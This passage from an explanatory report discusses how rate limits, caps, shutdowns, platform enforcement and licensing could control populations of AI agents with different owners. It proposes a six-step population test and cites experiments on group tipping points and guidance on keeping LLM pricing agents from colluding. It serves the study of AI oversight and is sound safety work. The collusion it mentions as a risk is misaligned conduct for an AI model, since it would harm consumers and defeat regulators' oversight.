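A rate limit slows a process, a cap limits how far it can go, and a shutdown ends it. If the sellers of the fly textbook could have changed their prices only every other day, the climb from $100 to $23.7 million would have taken about 15 weeks instead of seven. A cap of $200 would have stopped it in the third round. The cap is more effective, but somebody has to choose it in advance, and some out-of-print books are worth more than $200. A rate limit requires less knowledge of what is normal, but it helps only if someone uses the extra time to check what is happening.

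Shutdown requires a safe way to stop. In Wuhan, the cars caused the problem by stopping in the road. Restarting is also risky, because everything may come back at once. The UK government proposed that appliances restart at random times after a power cut, at first as voluntary guidance and from 2029 as a legal requirement.

When agents have different owners, the owners can't limit the combined load by themselves. Suppose a booking service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and ten owners each hold their agents to a combined 100. An eleventh owner with the same limit will overload the service, and none of the owners can see the total. The service has to enforce the overall cap.

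| Who | What they can limit or stop | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| An owner | Their own agents | Everyone else's |
| A platform | Every account on its site | The same agents elsewhere |
| A model provider | Agents that call its models | Agents on other models, including downloaded ones |
| A regulator | Anyone within its jurisdiction | Agents run from abroad, and anything too fast for a legal process |

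Platforms also need to know which accounts have the same owner. Moltbook averaged 88 accounts per owner, so a limit of ten posts a day per account would have allowed the average owner 880 posts a day.

The regulation of household electricity offers a possible model for controlling agents that belong to different owners. Under its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, the UK government has proposed licences for organisations that manage the electricity demand of many households. The draft appliance rules would let these organisations adjust the random delay before the devices they control switch on or off. Devices following their instructions would skip the delay, so one bad instruction could switch thousands of them at once. The government wants licence conditions to guard against this. Companies that run agents for thousands of customers pose a similar problem, but licensing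 them may be harder to enforce because servers are much easier to move abroad than household appliances.

### Testing a population before release

A developer who can't measure one agent's response to everything it will meet, as Baumann and Starnini's forecasts require, needs to run whole populations as well. A reasonable test would have six steps:

1. Run an independent baseline. If the agents already crowd onto one option, hiding information won't help.
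2. Let them interact, and repeat the run with many separate populations. If none of n populations fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 10%, and ruling out 1% takes about 300.
3. Vary the group size. In the naming game, small groups were less one-sided than large ones, so a test with 10 agents can miss how strongly 1,000 will favour one option.
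4. Mix in the models that the agents will meet after release, with the labels they will carry.
5. Start some populations in a bad state, with most agents wrong or with a committed minority.
6. Shut the population down in the middle of a run and restart it.

Hu's experiments with groups of small open-weight models show why the fourth and fifth steps matter. Mixed groups answered 60% to 66% of questions correctly on a test of common misconceptions, while their best member alone scored 71% to 77%. Groups usually reached the right answer if most members started with it, and the wrong one if most started wrong. Hu calculated that the tipping point was 36% to 39% of members starting with the right answer. An average over easy and hard questions would hide this pattern. Increasing the groups from 6 to 24 agents made no difference, but that range is too narrow to infer much about groups of thousands.

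A large company could afford such a test. Running 30 populations at each of three sizes (10, 100 and 1,000 agents), with 20 decisions per agent, takes 666,000 model calls for one mix of models, plus the calls for the baseline. Access is a bigger obstacle than money, because a developer can't easily obtain its competitors' agents with their real instructions and tools. A platform could run the test more easily, since those agents already use it.

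Official guidance is much less demanding. The UK's competition authority, the CMA, suggests that firms audit their pricing algorithms, test differently worded prompts and tell LLMs explicitly not to collude. It doesn't suggest testing a firm's agent against other firms' agents. Hammond and colleagues go further in their report on multi-agent risks. They call for testing models in multi-agent settings and studying how well simulations match deployment, but their recommendations have no legal force.

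It is unclear whether any law requires a population test. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but it doesn't prescribe a test with many interacting agents. The charger regulations instead require every device to have a feature that protects the group, a random delay, which an inspector can check for on a single charger.
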